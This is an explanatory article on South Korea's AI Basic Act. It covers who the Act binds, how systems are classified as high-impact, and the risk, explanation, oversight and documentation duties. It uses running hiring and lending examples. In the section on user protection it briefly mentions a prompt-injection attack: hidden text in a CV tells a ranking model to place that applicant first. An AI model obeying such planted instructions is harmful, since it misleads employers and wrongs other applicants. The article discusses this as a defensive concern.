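# South Korea's AI Basic Act: what it requires of companies and how it shapes their safety tools

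## What is the AI Basic Act, and whom does it bind?

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a national law on artificial intelligence, in force since 22 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting the country's AI industry and places duties on companies that develop AI or offer products and services that run on it. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers and enforces it. The law has several English names because translators render one Korean word as either "basic" or "framework". Its full title in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

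South Korea's AI Basic Act applies one set of rules to every industry, whereas most countries with strong AI companies adapt each sector's existing rules. The legal scholar Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, counts the Act as the first law of its kind to take full effect anywhere, since the European Union is still phasing in its own.

Lawmakers tabled the first bill in July 2020. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) wanted the law to state that companies could bring AI to market first and be regulated later. Civic groups objected, and in 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended removing the clause. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2024. The next National Assembly dropped the clause, merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024, as OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.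 The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, with a year to prepare before it took effect. In the final committee stage, the chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee had argued for passing the bill first and fixing its gaps by amendment, and one of those gaps concerned which companies the law binds.

The Act is as much an industrial-promotion law as a regulatory one. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) presented it as a step towards making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and it provides a legal basis for state support for research, training data, data centres, small firms and start-ups. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawmakers say 80 to 90 per cent of it is promotion. The English table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 46 articles, of which six (Articles 31 to 36) contain the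 duties on companies and 17 are in the chapter on technology and industry. The lawmakers' figure is therefore right only if nearly everything that is not a duty counts as promotion, including the definitions and the articles on government committees. The Act does still lean towards promotion, and Park reports that ministry officials have hinted that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion and accepted the duties to win support from civic groups and progressive lawmakers.

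### Act, decree and guidelines

The Act leaves most thresholds and procedures to the Enforcement Decree, a presidential decree with the force of law. MSIT explains how to comply in five sets of Guidelines, which cover how to decide whether AI is high-impact, what operators of such AI must do, how to assess its effect on people's rights, how to disclose and label AI, and how to manage the risks of the most capable models.

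A company must obey the Act and the decree. The Guidelines do not bind a court, but they show how MSIT intends to apply both, so a company that ignores them takes a risk with its regulator. Only the Guidelines are interpretive rather than binding, although Andrew Eichen, in an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the decree that way too.

MSIT missed its own June 2025 deadline for this work. It presented a first draft of the decree on 8 September and released draft Guidelines on 17 September. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced a formal comment period from 12 November to 22 December. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that two days after the period closed, the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and said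 it would keep the decree largely as drafted. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026. The decree and the Act took effect the next day, when MSIT also published the final Guidelines. Companies therefore saw the final rules at about the time they had to comply with them, though MSIT has said it will impose no fines for at least a year.

Further amendments to the Act came fully into force on 21 July 2026, mostly extending its measures to promote AI. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that they require public bodies to give AI products and services priority consideration when buying, and allow the state to help "AI-vulnerable" people with the cost of using AI. That group includes women returning from a career break and farm workers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*.

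### Developers, operators, users and affected persons

An online shop with no AI of its own might pay a model company for access to a language model, connect the model to its order system and put a chatbot on its website to answer customers. The model company is an AI developer because it develops AI and provides it to others. The shop is an AI-using operator because it offers a service that runs on a developer's AI. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* uses almost this case as the typical example in a newspaper column urging companies to map their own AI. The customer who types a question is a user. If the chatbot gives that customer somebody else's home address, the person who lives there is an affected person, because the system has affected their rights even though they never opened the chatbot.

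The Act places duties on developers and AI-using operators, together called "AI business operators", but not on users. Either type of operator may also add a guardrail, which is software that checks requests to the model or its outputs and blocks, changes or flags those that break a policy.

The shop is an operator because it provides the chatbot to others. Using the same model only to summarise internal documents would not by itself bring the shop under the Act, as 이 points out. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*, MSIT officials drew similar lines at a briefing two days before the Act took effect. Someone who builds an image generator as a hobby is not an operator unless they keep running and updating it for promotion or profit. A broadcaster that airs AI-made footage, or a creator who uploads it to YouTube,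 counts as a user.

One company can be both a developer and an AI-using operator. A company that sells access to its model and also runs its own public chatbot app is a developer in relation to its business customers and an AI-using operator in relation to the app's users. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, describes a company that develops its own generative AI and uses it to provide loan screening. That company also has both roles, and it has obligations for both generative and high-impact AI.

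An operator can also become a developer. Eichen explains that MSIT counts any modification that significantly affects a system's performance as development, and that a company that outsources the work may count as the developer if it controls the design closely enough. In the high-impact field, an operator that fundamentally changes the AI it bought takes on the developer's duties in addition to its own. MSIT considers how closely the system still resembles the original, whether its purpose has changed, and whether the first developer could have foreseen the change. MSIT gives the example of a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system.

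On those factors, the shop should not count as a developer while its chatbot answers questions about deliveries, and adding a guardrail would hardly change that. But if the shop started selling on credit and rebuilt the chatbot to decide which customers may borrow, it would have repurposed a general-purpose model for lending, one of the fields on the Act's high-impact list. If the system also met the rest of the test for high-impact AI, the shop would be a developer.

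What happens to the model company is less clear. Park finds no rule in either the Act or the Guidelines for reassigning roles after such a change, and no statement on whether general-purpose models are exempt from the high-impact duties. Eichen's account does not really contradict this, because it describes the duties the shop takes on but does not address which duties the model company may give up.

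### The company that decides about other people

It is harder to tell whom the Act binds when a business buys AI to make decisions about people outside the business. Park imagines a developer of recruitment software, a start-up that resells it, a company that hires with it and a job applicant. Under MSIT's Guidelines, the hiring company is a user because it receives an AI product. The duties fall on the developer and the reseller, and most of them protect the hiring company. In European law, by contrast, the hiring company is a "deployer" and has duties towards the applicant. English summaries of the Korean Act, including Shin & Kim's, can obscure this difference because they often translate "AI-using operator" as "AI deployer".

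The applicant gets much less. The Act's only duty concerning affected persons is to assess how high-impact AI may affect people's fundamental rights, and operators need only make an effort to do so. MSIT recommends in its Guidelines that operators consider affected persons elsewhere too, but Park sees no basis for that in the statute.

According to Park, MSIT chose this reading to spare businesses across the economy that merely use AI. Park thinks a court could reject it. The Act defines an AI-using operator by its *use* of a developer's AI, which describes the hiring company better than the firm that wrote or resold the software. The legislature also modeled the Act on the European law. But the same definition gives the ministry a counterargument, because an operator must also *provide* an AI product or service, and a company that screens its own applicants doesn't provide one. On the wording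 alone, I expect neither side would win easily.

Park is also a participant in this dispute, as a member of the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which sets national AI policy. Park led the drafting of a proposal that became the prototype for the council's own plan. In that plan, the council instructs MSIT to amend the Act so that it protects affected persons instead of users, and to divide the duties more clearly among those who develop, distribute and deploy AI. MSIT has set up a task force to do this.

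### Three regulatory tracks

A company's duties depend on its role and the kind of AI involved. The Act regulates three kinds. Generative AI produces text, sound, images, video or similar output. High-impact AI works in a listed field, such as lending, hiring or energy supply, and may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. High-performance AI is trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and also meets the decree's other criteria. If a system is of more than one kind, the duties for each apply. AI that serves only national defence or national security is exempt.

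| Track | Articles | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 31 (notice and labels) | AI-using operator |
| High-impact AI | 31 (notice) | AI-using operator |
| | 33 (check whether the AI is high-impact) | Developer and AI-using operator |
| | 34 (risk management and other safeguards) | Developer and AI-using operator |
| | 35 (impact assessment) | AI-using operator |
| High-performance AI | 32 (safety) | Developer |

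The right-hand column comes mostly from MSIT's rules and Guidelines. The Act addresses nearly all of these duties to "AI business operators" without distinguishing between types of operator. For Article 33, the table follows the Act's wording, which requires anyone who provides AI, or a product that uses it, to check its status beforehand. Park, however, reads the Guidelines as leaving that check to the developer.

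Only the first row applies to the shop with the delivery chatbot. The shop must tell customers that they are dealing with AI and mark what the chatbot produces, unless the use of AI is already obvious. The model company has duties under Article 32 only if its model is powerful enough.

### Companies outside Korea

The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI may affect users in Korea. A model company in California owes the same duties as one in Seoul. If it has no address or place of business in Korea, it may also have to appoint a domestic representative under Article 36. Article 29 of the decree makes this compulsory for a company that meets any one of three thresholds:

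- total revenue of at least KRW 1 trillion (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least KRW 10 billion (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The dollar figures are from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. Shorter summaries tend to leave out the reference periods, which can determine whether a company meets a threshold. An app that draws two million Koreans a day in spring but has lost most of them by October does not meet the user threshold. The revenue threshold of KRW 1 trillion counts sales worldwide, so a very large company with a small Korean business can meet it.

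The final decree also requires a representative from any company that MSIT has fined for disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. MSIT's draft would instead have applied this requirement to any company that it asked for data after an incident involving an AI service.

The representative must have an address or place of business in Korea. Shin & Kim list three tasks: submitting the safety results that Article 32 requires for high-performance AI, asking MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supporting the safeguards for high-impact AI. A company that fails to appoint a required representative can be fined. At the January 2026 briefing, officials said only Google and OpenAI met the criteria at the time. Smaller foreign companies still have the other duties but don't need to appoint a representative.

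## Which AI systems count as high-impact?

Under Article 2(4) of the Act, an AI system is high-impact if it is used in a listed field and may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. A company with such a system must manage the system's risks, explain its results and keep people in charge of it. European law instead sorts AI into four levels of risk, according to a comparison of the two laws by the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank on data policy.

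### The listed fields

In CSET's translation, slightly shortened, the Act names ten fields:

- energy supply;
- the production of drinking water;
- systems for providing and using health care;
- the development and use of medical devices, including digital ones;
- the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities;
- the analysis and use of biometric information, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests;
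- judgments or evaluations with a significant impact on an individual's rights and obligations, such as employment and loan assessments;
- the major operations and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems;
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a public service or collecting charges for it;
- the assessment of pupils in early childhood, primary and secondary education.

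An eleventh entry lets the government use a presidential decree, which needs no vote in the National Assembly, to add any other area with a significant impact on life, physical safety or basic rights. It does not appear to have added any. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (Guidelines on the duties of high-impact operators) lists the same ten fields, as does 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, an August newspaper column by a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks how companies affect human rights, reports that many critics of the draft decree thought the definition much too narrow.

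The fields vary widely in scope. The energy supply entry covers the core business of a whole industry. The education entry covers only the assessment of pupils through secondary school, so it excludes a tool that marks university exams. The biometric entry covers police use of face recognition to find a suspect, but not a face scanner at an office door. The entry on judgments about individuals is the broadest because it lists employment and lending only as examples. 정 regards it as the entry under which a system most easily counts as high-impact in practice.

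Whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends on what it is used for, not on the company's industry. 정 gives the example of a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI. Making car parts is not on the list of high-impact uses, but hiring is. By the same logic, an electricity company that uses AI to write its staff newsletter is not using that AI to supply energy.

However, a company that uses a high-impact system does not always owe the duties that come with it. If the car-parts maker bought its screening software, MSIT considers it a user, which owes none of them.

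### Is the effect significant?

The Act's definition of high-impact AI has two conditions, use in a listed field and a significant effect. MSIT's Guidelines test for them in that order and add a method for judging significance, which the Act leaves open. The significance condition itself comes from the Act, although Eichen presents it as the ministry's addition, on the view that the statute seems to cover all AI in the listed fields.

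English versions of the Act describe the threshold for high-impact AI differently. CSET's version covers AI with the potential to "significantly impact" life, safety or rights. The Korean text also covers AI that may put them at risk, and Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI BASIC ACT GUIDELINE COMMENTARY SERIES (3)* (2025), a law firm's guide to the draft Guidelines, includes that wording. A system can therefore qualify because of what it might do when it fails, even if it normally runs well.

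According to 정, the factors are a risk's reach, severity and frequency, what happens if the AI malfunctions, and how much a person actually intervenes. The Enforcement Decree names similar factors in general terms. The Guidelines supply criteria and examples for each sector, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Eichen reports further questions for decisions about individuals: whether life or safety is at issue, whether the decision significantly changes someone's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm.

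Under the draft Guidelines that Bae, Kim & Lee reviewed, a company weighs the nature of the right at stake and how much the AI heightens the risk to it, but doesn't calculate a score. MSIT encouraged companies to use indicators but not to rely on them alone, and asked them to consider the system's benefits and social acceptability as well. That last request mixes the question of how large a risk is with whether it is justified, because benefits can justify a risk without reducing it. Two careful companies with similar systems could well disagree about whether those systems are high-impact.

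Human involvement is a factor in many sectors. Eichen explains that AI is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority reviews the substance of its output and makes the final decision. Merely approving the output is not enough. 정 argues that if recruiters adopt the AI's ranking unchanged, a human name on the approval form will hardly show that the AI had little influence. A screen with only an "approve" button can even count against the company, because it leaves a record that the review was a formality.

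It is harder to decide whether a system is high-impact when an employee consults the AI's score along with other material, because someone then has to work out how much the score influenced the outcome. 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that the lawyer Kang Ji-won thinks the criteria for this need to be clearer.

Human supervision is one of the duties that come with high-impact status, but a company that has people properly review every decision from the start may never acquire that status. It would then also avoid the other duties, such as explaining the AI's results. That seems reasonable while the reviewers stay independent, but less so once they have learned to trust the AI's score.

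In some sectors, human oversight does not affect whether a system counts as high-impact. A medical device's status depends on its class under a separate law, the Digital Medical Products Act, as Eichen notes. A high-impact device would therefore keep that status even if a doctor checked every result.

There are few examples of existing systems that qualify. The news site Bizhankook names self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above, which need no human intervention. They meet both conditions, since they operate in transport and nobody is driving who could correct a mistake. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) clearly expects hiring systems to qualify too, because it attached to its Guidelines a sample compliance document filled in for recruitment.

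### Two hiring tools

정 compares two hiring tools to show that the field an AI system is used in does not alone decide whether it counts as high-impact. One tool corrects typing errors in job applications, and the other scores and ranks the applicants.

Both tools are used in hiring, so both meet the condition about the field, although the firm could argue that a spelling corrector makes no judgment about anyone. The ranking tool can affect applicants more seriously, because if it malfunctions, a suitable applicant may lose the chance of a job without ever learning why. A malfunction in the corrector puts a wrong word in an application that the recruiter still reads.

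If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 top-ranked applications, the tool has rejected 380 people with no human review. By the time anyone notices a mistake, somebody else has the job, so the harm is hard to undo. The same thing happens with every vacancy. On these facts, the ranking tool is high-impact and the corrector is not.

If the recruiter instead reads all 400 applications, forms a view of each and uses the scores only as a check, the same ranking tool would generally fall outside the category, on Eichen's account of the Guidelines. The software firm has to classify the tool before selling it, but the answer depends on how its customers will work. It would be safer to assume that some of them will read only the top of the list.

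The corrector could also become high-impact if the firm adds a feature that reports how many errors each applicant made. That count would give employers a rough measure of carelessness, so the tool would be evaluating people.

### The review before launch

Article 33 requires an AI business operator to review whether its AI is high-impact before providing the AI, or a product or service that uses it. The company makes this judgment itself, but it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for confirmation. The ministry opened an online channel for these requests when the Act took effect, but it instructs companies to review their systems first and ask only if they still need confirmation. Asking is optional, according to the ministry's Guidelines. A company that concludes its AI is high-impact can carry out the duties without asking.

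Eichen reports that operators must document their assessment of whether a system is high-impact, and 정 points out that this matters most when a company finds that its system is not. A company with a high-impact system will produce many documents in the course of complying, but a company without one has only the record of the assessment to show that it did the review. That record should state which AI the company examined, which fields it compared the AI with and why it thought the effect was not significant. The decree requires operators to keep documents on their measures for high-impact AI for five years. Its wording does not extend to a finding that a system falls outside the category, but a cautious company would keep that record just as long.

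To ask for confirmation, a company submits an overview of the product or service and of the training data. MSIT generally has 30 days to answer and can extend this once by another 30. It can also consult an expert committee, according to Baker Botts. 정 advises companies to allow for the wait when planning a launch. Companies can get free advice from a support desk beforehand, but the desk will not classify their systems.

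Many companies are evidently unsure whether their systems count as high-impact. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that 117 of the 461 online enquiries the desk had received by late September 2026 concerned high-impact status. Those were requests for advice, not formal requests under Article 33. MSIT does not appear to have published how many formal requests it has received or how many systems it has confirmed as high-impact.

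Eichen describes MSIT's answer on whether a system is high-impact as administrative guidance that does not bind a court. If MSIT tells a company in writing that its system is not high-impact, the company can reasonably expect the ministry to stand by that view. But a rejected applicant who sues the company can still ask a judge to find that the system is high-impact.

Companies that buy AI also rely on the developer's judgment about whether a system is high-impact. 정 recommends that their contracts give them the right to see that judgment and the documents behind it.

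### Does a bank that lends with its own model provide AI?

A high-impact system can leave nobody with duties if the company that runs it is not an AI business operator. Kang, of Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this problem at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026. For example, a bank that builds its own model and uses it internally to screen loan applications might argue that the Act does not apply to it because it provides loans, not AI. 김 reports that Kang did not endorse this argument but warned that the current wording leaves room for it and asked for a clearer definition.

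Read literally, the definitions that the Ministry of Science and ICT quotes in its Guidelines make the bank neither a developer nor an AI-using operator. A developer must *provide* its AI as well as develop it, and the bank has not provided its model to anyone. An AI-using operator must work with AI *that a developer has provided*. The bank's model came from no outside developer, so the bank has trouble fitting that definition even if a loan counts as an AI service.

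Articles 31 and 34 weigh against the bank's argument but do not defeat it, because they bind only AI business operators. Article 31 requires operators to give notice for products and services that *use* high-impact AI, and Article 34 extends the safety duties to those products and services. A loan approved by a model is easy to describe as such a service, but the bank would have duties under these articles only if it already counted as an operator on other grounds.

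The ministry's explanation of the terms helps the applicant more. It treats an AI system as an AI product, and a service that uses an AI product as an AI service. On that view, a bank that uses its own model to lend provides an AI service, and the applicant is its user. Eichen's account supports this reading, because it says the rules exclude internal use for experiments, testing or reference. That exclusion would be unnecessary if all internal use were exempt. Shin & Kim also assume that the Act applies when they describe a company that screens loans with its own generative AI.

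The list of high-impact uses also counts against the literal reading. Loan assessment is one of only two examples in the entry on judgments about individuals, and banks are the obvious companies to carry it out. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant to exempt a bank because it builds its model instead of buying it. When a bank buys a model, the developer still owes duties even if MSIT treats the bank as only a user, but under the literal reading no one has any duty when the bank builds its own.

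The bank's argument is strongest on the definitions and weak almost everywhere else. A court that gave weight to the Act's purpose would probably reject it. But the broader reading relies heavily on Guidelines that do not bind courts, and a court might hesitate to read a definition broadly when fines depend on it. If the bank's argument succeeded, the immediate effect on the applicant would be the loss of notice that AI had assessed them. Kang argues that people who do not know this cannot contest the result.

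Large companies worry about the opposite reading. On 29 October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, their main lobby group, announced that it had sent MSIT 19 proposals for improving the law. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that the top item was AI that companies build for their own staff. The federation objects that such AI may carry the same duties as a commercial service, and that the law has no clear rule on this.

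This fear looks exaggerated for a single company when nobody outside it receives the AI, as with the shop that summarises its own documents. Corporate groups have more reason for concern because a holding company and its subsidiaries are separate legal entities. A subsidiary that builds a tool and shares it with the others may well be providing AI to them. The federation wants such sharing to count as internal use if the group meets certain security and management requirements.

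The federation does not ask for relief where in-house AI is high-impact, so its proposal would not help the bank. Kang and the federation have opposite concerns, but an amendment that applied duties to in-house AI only when it is high-impact might satisfy both.

If one company turns another's general office tool into a high-impact service, the federation also wants the company that changed the tool's purpose to manage the risks. It would require developers to give operators that use their AI the documents they need on risks, explanations and user protection. Operators can already ask for this material, but the decree only requires developers to make an effort to cooperate. In return, the federation would end the requirement to publish compliance measures for high-impact AI on a website or at the company's premises. It argues that much of this information is core technology, so companies can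 disclose little of it anyway.

The federation also wants a narrower definition of generative AI. The Act's definition covers AI that produces output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. The federation fears this could include models that only calculate a score or a probability, in which case the bank's lending model might also need a label. It also pressed MSIT to finish its detailed notices on safety duties. The ministry had published a draft for high-impact AI in March and one for high-performance AI in July, but had adopted neither by late October.

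### Insurance, investment and work after hiring

Even a company that clearly provides AI may not know whether its field is on the list, mostly because the entry on employment and loan assessments includes the words "such as". Kang gives insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions after hiring as examples of unclear cases.

Refusing to insure someone is much like refusing them a loan, and 정 thinks that AI in insurance underwriting could qualify. Pricing is less clear, because a slightly higher premium changes little for the customer, but one the customer cannot afford amounts to a refusal. Automated investing fits the law's wording less well. It can cost people their savings, but the AI mostly evaluates shares, not the person who owns them. Kang wants the law to specify the tasks it covers so that companies can predict whether a service counts, but does not want to put all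 of these services in the category. 김 reports that some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact.

The Act's examples of high-impact AI include hiring (*chaeyong* in the Korean text) but not decisions about existing employees. *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, Rhim's guide for multinational employers from the law firm Littler, suggests that the category may include tools for performance evaluation, promotion, pay and discipline, on the grounds that the statute expressly refers to employment-related judgments, a broader term than the Korean word. Such tools can still qualify under the Act's general words about judgments that significantly affect an individual's rights and obligations, and 정 reads the entry that way for staff appraisals and promotion. The case would be strong for dismissal based on an AI's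 evaluation and much weaker for the allocation of next week's shifts.

A bill before the National Assembly would settle the question by adding AI that significantly influences job placement, work allocation and personnel management to the high-impact list. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers proposed it (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The bill would protect employees and others who provide labour, which could matter to delivery riders and drivers who get their jobs from an app. The sponsors argue that such AI can control workers excessively and threaten their job security. The government could make the same change by decree under the open clause, without waiting for the Assembly.

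The bill was one of nine that lawmakers introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Another, from Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety. The government would select models based on the danger they pose, whereas the present list is based on the field in which AI is used.

MSIT's Guidelines exempt AI used as a research and development tool from the high-impact duties, but drug companies cannot tell whether this covers AI that searches for new drug candidates or predicts whether a compound is toxic. The federation wants MSIT to list toxicity prediction before clinical trials and the analysis of research data as examples of AI that is not high-impact, 박 reports. It also asks for a single office where companies could get the views of both the health ministry and the drug regulator.

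Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, argues that the criteria belong in the Act or in binding regulations, where companies can rely on them. Seon says that what counts as a "significant" effect depends on one's point of view, yet determines which companies have duties, as 조 reports. The argument has some support, since MSIT revised its Guidelines on determining high-impact status only a week after publishing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

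Moving the detail into the decree would give companies and the people their AI assesses a text that binds the courts, unlike the Guidelines or the ministry's answers under Article 33. Someone would still have to judge whether a recruiter had really read the applications. The ministry could also object that it needs to correct its examples quickly while the technology changes, and that the decree already contains the general factors.

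## What must a company do once its AI is high-impact?

Article 34 requires a company that provides high-impact AI to manage the AI's risks, explain its results, protect its users, keep people in charge of it and document all of this. Article 35 adds a weaker duty to try to assess how the AI may affect people's fundamental rights.

Suppose company A builds a model that scores job applicants, and company B runs it on a recruitment site where employers advertise jobs and see the applicants in ranked order. A is the AI developer and B is the AI-using operator. Under MSIT's interpretation, the employers are users and the applicants are affected persons. If employers mostly follow the ranking, the system is high-impact.

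Both companies owe all five duties in Article 34, but MSIT assigns each one the part that company can control. A controls the training data and the design, while B controls how the system runs on the site and receives the complaints. Eichen contrasts this with European law, which places most of the burden on the provider.

Article 34 describes each binding duty in a line or two, then allows the Ministry of Science and ICT to set out the details in a notice and recommend that companies follow it. In its Guidelines, the ministry quotes articles of such a notice, which was still a draft in late October 2026, and adds self-check questions. A company may manage risk in another way, but it must be able to show that its method meets Article 34. A company also complies if it has already taken equivalent measures under another law that the decree recognises for this purpose.

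### Risk management

The risk management plan must cover the system from development to withdrawal. Each company identifies risks to life, safety and fundamental rights, judges how severe and frequent they are, decides what to do about them, and checks whether that worked.

Company A looks for risks that arise in design, data collection, training and testing. If its model learned from past hiring decisions, A would check whether the model repeats an old preference for men. Company B looks for risks that arise in use, such as employers reading only the top ten names, and updates its list of risks from incident reports and complaints. Either company can remove, reduce or monitor a risk, or accept it if it is minor.

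MSIT does not prescribe a way to score risks. One example it offers is a method that the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, designed for general-purpose AI. The assessor scores each risk from one to three on how far the AI departs from its goals and from human values, how soon the harm would appear, and how widely it would spread, then multiplies the three scores to get a total between 1 and 27. The method fits hiring poorly, because a grave harm to a single applicant gets one point for spread and so cannot total more than nine.

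If A builds on an open-source model, it can't examine everything inside the model. MSIT suggests that A check the model's published weaknesses, test it mainly through its inputs and outputs, and correct it with filters, instructions or smaller-scale further training.

Each company must also put a person or team in charge of risk. That person can hold another post, which helps small firms. MSIT is less clear about how independent the person or team must be. The main text of the Guidelines requires separation from planning and development, while the question-and-answer section only recommends separation from the development department.

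The main records are the plan, the list of risks, and what each company did about those risks. Company A needs a set of tests to repeat on every new version of the model, and people who deliberately try to make the model fail. Company B mostly needs a reliable log of incidents.

### Explanation

Companies must plan how they will explain the AI's final result, the main criteria behind it, and a summary of its training data. To support these explanations, A documents how the model works and its limits, and records the format, size, source and processing of the training data. The training data overview is an internal record, and A decides how much of it to pass on.

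B writes a plan for answering users that specifies who can ask, which functions they can ask about, the time limit and what they will receive. It also tells users which department to contact. In MSIT's example of an imaginary medical product, customer service takes the request, the product team retrieves the original image and the analysis log, the legal team can check the draft for trade secrets, and customer service sends the answer. To follow this procedure, B needs logs that link each score to the data and model version that produced it.

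The duty to explain applies only "to the extent technically feasible". According to the Ministry of Science and ICT, a company does not have to explain every reason for every judgment. It should individually explain a result that materially affects someone's rights, such as a ranking that determines who gets an interview, but can describe the system in general terms if the output matters little.

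A large neural network's score is difficult to explain because the applicant's data pass through millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace the score back to reasons like those a recruiter would give. Developers use methods that estimate which parts of the input affected the score. One of them, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), adds the features of an application in every possible order and averages the change each one makes to the score.

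Suppose an average applicant scores 50. One applicant's work experience alone would raise the score to 60, their test result alone would raise it to 55, and the two together raise it to 75. Experience adds 10 points if counted first and 20 if counted second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 15. The test result adds 5 or 15, so it gets 10. The credits sum to the 25 points above average, but 10 of those points came from the combination, and SHAP split them in half. With hundreds of features, the software usually samples the possible orders, so the credits are approximate.

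The method works best when the score has a simple structure. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool from Seoul National University that uses SHAP to explain a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. That risk score adds up many small contributions from genetic variants, so it makes sense to break it down by gene. The method is less suited to a neural network that reads whole job applications, because its score is not a simple sum.

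B can therefore meet the duty with an approximate explanation that states its limits. MSIT's sample answer about a chest X-ray does only that. It points to a shadow on the image, explains that the shadow resembles patterns in confirmed cancer cases, and warns that the system is less accurate for rare diseases. It does not tell the patient how the model weighed this evidence.

A must still describe its training data despite the limit, because it knows what data it used. If A started from an open-source model whose training data are secret, MSIT suggests recording the type of source, such as public or licensed data.

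The wording of Article 34 leaves unclear whether "feasible" refers to the model the company chose or to a simpler one that would also have worked. If it refers to the chosen model, a company can reduce its duty by choosing an opaque one. The article does not require companies to choose the simpler model.

### User protection

User protection covers privacy, safe design, testing, monitoring and complaints. Under the division Eichen sets out, A must collect its data lawfully, make the system robust, build in error detection and an emergency stop, and defend it against attack. For a ranking model, an attack could be hidden text in a CV that instructs the model to put that applicant first. A also tests the system against a range of risky scenarios and stores its outputs for later analysis.

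B tests the system again on its own site, because real applications may look quite different from A's test set. It also sets limits on use, such as barring employers from running the ranking on their existing staff. A guardrail can enforce some of these limits. B opens a channel for complaints, reports errors back to A, and prepares procedures for redress and compensation. Users must be able to suspend their use, object to a decision and ask for an explanation. The records are mainly test reports, data-handling documents and a file of complaints and the action taken on each.

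### Human oversight

A decides when a person should intervene and builds the tools for doing so, including diagnostics and the emergency stop. B applies A's criteria, gives its staff access to the tools, and keeps the ability to pause, restart or switch off the system. Both companies schedule inspections. A trains B's staff, and B trains the employers who use the ranking.

MSIT lets companies decide, based on the risk, whether human oversight means intervening constantly or only in exceptional cases, and it does not require them to hire specialists. It cares more about whether someone has clear authority and clear criteria for stepping in immediately when something goes wrong. B might let the ranking run normally but set an alert for a sudden fall in the share of women near the top. The person on duty could then suspend the ranking and show employers the applicants in the order they applied.

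Some evidence suggests that, in a field like hiring, the authority to stop an AI system matters more than the technical means to do so. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms. Two language models coded the incidents, so the proportions are rough. The pattern still fits the recruitment site, where B can switch off a ranking in seconds but may have nobody responsible for deciding to do it.

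Perez also surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from five jurisdictions, including Korea, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system may run again. B would do well to write down both.

### Documentation and publication

Each company records its measures in what MSIT calls a "safety and trust document". It can adapt MSIT's standard form or refer to internal documents that already contain the information. The company must keep the evidence for five years, on paper or electronically, and give the document to MSIT on request.

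Article 27 of the decree also requires each company to publish four things on its website or at its premises:

- the main points of its risk management, including its policy and organisation;
- the main points of its explanation plan;
- its measures for protecting users;
- the name and contact details of the person who oversees the AI.

A company can leave out trade secrets. MSIT advises companies to describe their management and the procedures for users' rights more than the technology. An applicant who reads B's website would learn whom to contact, but probably not how the model treats a career break.

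### Relying on the developer's measures

Under the decree, B counts as having taken measures on risk management, explanation or user protection if A has already taken them and B has not made a major change to the system.

It is less clear what B must still do. Eichen thinks B must build A's measures into its own compliance programme and add measures for risks specific to its site. The decree's wording is more lenient, because it treats B as having carried out "all or part" of what A did. In its Guidelines, MSIT expects B to have a risk plan for operation but lets B adopt A's plan as its own.

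The disagreement matters less than it seems, because A cannot perform all of B's duties. A can test the model, but it can't run B's complaint channel or find out how employers behave on B's site. B also needs A's paperwork. In a column on high-impact AI published under the reporter 정's byline, the lawyer 이근우 warns that a company can count duties someone else performed only if it can prove that they were performed.

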